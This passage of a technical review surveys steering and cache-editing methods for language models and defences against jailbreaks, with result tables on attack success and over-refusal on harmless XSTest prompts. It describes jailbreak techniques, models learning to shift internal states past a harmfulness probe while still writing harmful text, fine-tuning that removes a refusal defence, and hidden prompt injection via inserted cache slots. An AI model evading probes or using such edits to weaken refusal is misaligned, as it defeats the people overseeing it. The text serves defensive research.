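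Checking only for garbled output can also miss a loss of accuracy. In another test, Qwen answered questions from documents stored in its cache while a different vector made its style more formal. It answered 72.5% of the questions correctly without steering. Accuracy hardly changed at steering strengths up to 0.7, but fell to 67.0% at 1 and 40.5% at 2.

Accuracy also depends on the template. When Pustovit cached the documents without the chat markers, accuracy fell from 65.2% to 59.2% in Qwen and from 61.5% to 56.0% in Llama. Pustovit suggests that the markers switch the model into the right mode. The markers could do this with a constant signal, but an edit that disturbed that signal could still reduce accuracy.

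### Adding slots and boosting attention

A developer can also add to the existing cache without changing it. In *Memory Inception*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) run a short description, such as "extraverted", through the model and store the resulting keys and values in extra slots outside the visible conversation. Only selected attention heads can read these slots. In Qwen3 30B, these heads are in 5 of the 48 layers.

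For a single group of $M$ slots in Qwen3, a selected head's output is

$$o = (1-\pi)\,u_{\text{text}} + \pi\,u_{\text{slots}}, \qquad \pi = \frac{e^\beta}{1+e^\beta},$$

$$\beta = \log\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} e^{s_m}\right) + c.$$

Here $s_m$ measures how well slot $m$ matches the current query, and $c$ is a boost the developer chooses. The length of the conversation doesn't appear in the formula, so the slots avoid the dilution that can weaken a system prompt.

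Liu and colleagues tested whether the effect lasts by adding long passages in the opposite style. On average, the slots kept their effect better than a prompt did, as the formula predicts. The effect still weakened for a "dismissive" style, so avoiding dilution doesn't guarantee lasting control.

They also measured side effects on personality by subtracting the average shift in other traits from the shift in the intended trait. In open-ended writing, all three methods shifted Llama 3.1 8B's other traits more on average than the intended one, with scores of −0.52 for prompting, −0.60 for the slots and −0.87 for activation steering. Qwen3 scored higher with prompting (0.26) and the slots (0.44), but not with activation steering (−0.93).

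Another test changed the desired style partway through a conversation. Qwen scored 0.82 for following the new style with the slots, compared with 0.44 with prompting, but the judged quality of its replies fell from 8.54 to 7.75. Liu and colleagues found no meaningful loss on general knowledge or school mathematics.

Other methods increase attention to instructions already in the prompt. Liu and colleagues describe three, called Spotlight, SEKA and PRISM-Δ. In the simplest version of the idea, the software adds a constant $b$ to the attention scores of the instruction's tokens. If their original share of the weight is $p$, it becomes

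$$p' = \frac{p\,e^b}{1-p+p\,e^b}.$$

With $p$ at 2% and $b$ at 2.3, the new share is about 17%. The share for the rest of the text falls from 98% to 83%, so a strong boost could make the model neglect the user's question. Boosting the role marker instead of the instruction's words would help only if the marker held useful information, and there is little evidence that markers store instructions.

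### One token or every token

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, compare short and continuous steering more directly. They hold the direction and type of edit fixed and vary how many tokens they steer, starting at the final prompt token. Across four models and five tasks, short steering, sometimes of a single token, often kept much of the control of continuous steering and preserved general ability better. Prompting remained competitive with steering.

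They also explain how one edited token can imitate an added instruction. Suppose that, before normalisation, the last prompt token has attention weight $a$ and value $v$, and an added instruction token would have weight $a_p$ and value $v_p$. One token can replace both if its weight and value are

$$a' = a + a_p, \qquad v' = \frac{a\,v + a_p\,v_p}{a+a_p}.$$

If $a = 1$ and $a_p = 3$, the edited token needs a weight of 4 and a value that is one quarter original and three quarters instruction. Zhu and Zhu prove that such an edit exists if some direction changes the attention weight without changing the value. The result holds for one head and one query, and for some other queries suitably related to it. Elsewhere the error can grow with distance, and matching a longer instruction is generally harder. The proof doesn't show that one vector can imitate an instruction throughout the model.

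In another experiment, steering at the start still affected the format of the final answer after a period of reasoning. It isn't clear why the effect lasts. Later tokens might attend to the edited state, or the edit might change the early reasoning, which then influences the rest. Forcing the same reasoning text in the steered and unsteered runs would distinguish these explanations.

Template positions may not be special either. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) steers a random fraction of tokens:

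$$s_t = m_t\,\alpha\,v, \qquad m_t \sim \text{Bernoulli}(p).$$

Here $m_t$ is 1 if the software steers token $t$ and 0 otherwise. Raising $p$ strengthens the effect but reduces fluency. Random selection requires no assumption about which tokens matter, but *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) points out that it ignores the model's current state. According to *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), prompting acts like steering with a different strength at each token, so uniform steering may not be ideal.

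Comparing the final template token with a random prompt token, at matched levels of control, would show whether the template position matters.

### Why steering fails on some prompts

A vector that works on average can fail on a particular prompt. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) offers a geometric explanation, in which the change from an ordinary answer to the desired one is the sum of changes in many concepts. Different combinations of concept changes can have the same sum. In two dimensions, for example, a change of (1, 1) could come from concepts along (1, 0) and (0, 1), or from a third concept along (1, 1).

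A steering vector averaged over many prompts usually has a component outside the ideal direction for any one prompt. That component may strengthen the intended concept for one prompt and a competing concept for another, even when the overall change looks the same. According to the paper, steering can therefore be predictable on average but not for single prompts. In its experiments on Gemma 2B, this component made the concept appear sooner but also corrupted the text sooner.

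The geometry is a hypothesis, and the experiments used small models. If the hypothesis is roughly right, a safety method needs to be tested on its worst cases, because an edit that restores refusal on most jailbreaks could have no effect on some, or even make them work better.

### Using a template probe during the reply

Leong and colleagues use information from the template without relying on the template's state at the moment of attack. They train a harmfulness probe at a template position $\tau$ and layer $\ell$, then apply it to every token $i$ of the reply. If the score exceeds a threshold $\lambda$, they add the probe's direction to the model's state:

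$$x_i^\ell \leftarrow x_i^\ell + \alpha\,d_\tau^\ell \quad \text{if } x_i^\ell \cdot d_\tau^\ell > \lambda.$$

Otherwise they leave the state unchanged. The change is meant to strengthen a signal of harm that is too weak on its own to make the model refuse. In Llama 3 8B, probes from the middle layers could still separate harmful from harmless replies across the first 50 tokens.

The table shows attack success rates on harmful requests. AIM is a fixed role-play prompt, AmpleGCG adds a generated suffix, and PAIR has another model repeatedly rewrite the request.

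| Attack | Gemma 2 9B, before | Gemma 2 9B, after | Llama 3 8B, before | Llama 3 8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 89.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AmpleGCG | 62.3% | 5.7% | 29.6% | 3.1% |
| PAIR | 94.3% | 11.9% | 56.6% | 16.2% |

The method worked as intended against these attacks. As with inserted headers, a check during the reply can use evidence that wasn't available at the end of the prompt. But attack success doesn't measure how often the method makes the model refuse harmless requests. For example, a reply about the history of explosives might cross the threshold, and the edit would then push its score higher.

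Like other directions from the last template token, the probe's direction may combine signals for harm and refusal, so the edit might strengthen the model's recognition of harm or add refusal directly.

### Capping the Assistant Axis

Activation capping also makes its edit conditional, but it targets persona. Lu and colleagues set a minimum value $\tau$ for how far the model's state lies towards the Assistant end of their axis. If $v$ is the axis, scaled to length one, the edit is

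$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(h \cdot v - \tau,\ 0).$$

With $\tau = 5$ and a projection of 2, the formula adds $3v$ and brings the projection up to 5. A projection of 7 stays the same.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a closely related rule, which adds $2\alpha(\tau - h \cdot v)$ along the axis $v$ when the projection $h \cdot v$ is below the threshold $\tau$. At $\alpha = 0.5$ this is the same as capping, and at $\alpha = 1$ it moves the projection as far above the threshold as it was below.

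Lu and colleagues capped activations at every token in several layers, 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Harmful replies to persona-based jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. But without capping, these jailbreaks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, so a 60% reduction would still leave a success rate of about 26% to 36%.

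They chose the settings by their results on the same jailbreaks and ability tests, which may make the trade-off look slightly better than it would on new data. The cap was close to the Assistant's average position, so the edit may change a substantial share of ordinary replies. None of the four tests measures fiction or role-play, where users may legitimately want the model to move away from the Assistant persona.

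Capping did help in several long conversations outside those tests. In one, a user came to believe they had discovered a new theory of AI consciousness. The unmodified Qwen encouraged the belief and dismissed the concerns of the user's family, while the capped version was more cautious and supportive of the user's wellbeing. Lu and colleagues replayed the original user messages for the comparison, so a real user might have responded differently to the capped replies.

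Because the software applies the cap at every token, its effect doesn't depend on the model continuing to attend to an early marker. Lu and colleagues don't compare this cap with one applied only at the assistant header. They found that a useful effect required capping several layers together, so a single edit at one layer might do little.

### Training harm and refusal to rise together

Chua and colleagues change the model's weights so that recognising harm leads more reliably to refusal. Their method, HARC, trains small additions to the weights. For harmful prompts, it penalises the model when its state is too weakly aligned with either the harmfulness direction at the last instruction token or the refusal direction at the last template token:

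$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0, m-p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0, m-p_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here each $p$ is the cosine similarity between the model's state and the corresponding direction, and $m$ is the target. For harmless prompts, the loss penalises positive similarity with either direction. Chua and colleagues apply the same rule to the average state over the first 32 tokens of the reply. They also train the model on written refusals and penalise changes to its predictions on harmless text.

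The next table gives the average success rate of four jailbreaks, the refusal rate on harmless XSTest prompts, and average performance on five ability tests. RepBend and Circuit Breakers also train the model's internal representations. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: attacks | XSTest | Ability | Qwen2.5 7B: attacks | XSTest | Ability |
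|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.0% | 10.9% | 66.8% | 63.2% | 9.1% | 71.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7% | 23.9% | 64.7% | 25.7% | 33.9% | 63.0% |
| Circuit Breakers | 12.0% | 11.3% | 66.6% | 50.9% | 5.7% | 70.1% |
| RepBend | 7.8% | 87.8% | 55.1% | 1.9% | 100.0% | 46.2% |
| HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 67.0% | 13.3% | 2.6% | 71.7% |
| HARC with DPO | 1.5% | 10.0% | 66.0% | 26.0% | 5.7% | 71.1% |

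Of the methods in the table, HARC has the best balance. RepBend blocks more attacks but makes Qwen refuse every XSTest prompt. Adding DPO to HARC helps Llama but roughly doubles the attack success rate in Qwen, so the benefit of combining methods doesn't always transfer between models.

The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning uses the same training prompts but doesn't isolate the effect of the directions, because HARC also protects the model's predictions on harmless text, which could account for some of its lower refusal rate. The coupling loss has two separate parts that push both signals up on harmful prompts, but neither part requires one signal to cause the other.

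Training at only the prompt positions or only the reply positions reduced average attack success about as much as training at both. The versions differed in which attacks they resisted. The main advantage of training at both positions was that the model refused harmless prompts least often.

HARC does much less against CodeAttack, which hides a request in computer code. Its success rate fell only from 35.0% to 29.0% in Llama 3.1 8B. Chua and colleagues say that these prompts start almost perpendicular to both directions and therefore give the loss little gradient. But for a vector $h$ at an angle $\theta$ to a unit direction $v$,

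$$\left\lVert \nabla_h \cos(h,v) \right\rVert = \frac{\sin\theta}{\lVert h\rVert}.$$

For a given length of $h$, this is largest when the two are perpendicular. A simpler explanation is that the training data had too few requests disguised as code. Training on more such requests would test this explanation.

Chua and colleagues recompute the directions every 200 training steps because training can make the old ones inaccurate. In *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, models trained with a fixed probe learned to shift their internal states across its decision boundary while still producing mostly harmful text. Harm remained linearly detectable, so the training had made the probe unreliable without removing what it was meant to detect.

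Further fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples was enough to break HARC's defence. Chua and colleagues suggest that changing only a small part of the model's state preserves its abilities but also makes the change easier to reverse.

### Who can edit the state

Edits to the model's state at the same template position can restore or weaken refusal. Experiments by Leong and colleagues show both effects, and anyone running an open model can make either edit.

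Cache edits can also be hard to notice because they leave the visible conversation unchanged. Liu and colleagues warn that people could use inserted slots for hidden prompt injections, and recommend disclosure, access controls and audit logs. Recomputing the cache from the visible tokens could reveal such an edit. In Pustovit's tests, unedited caches gave the same answers as the full text on all 700 questions, so a clear mismatch in a properly matched setup would be a reason to investigate.
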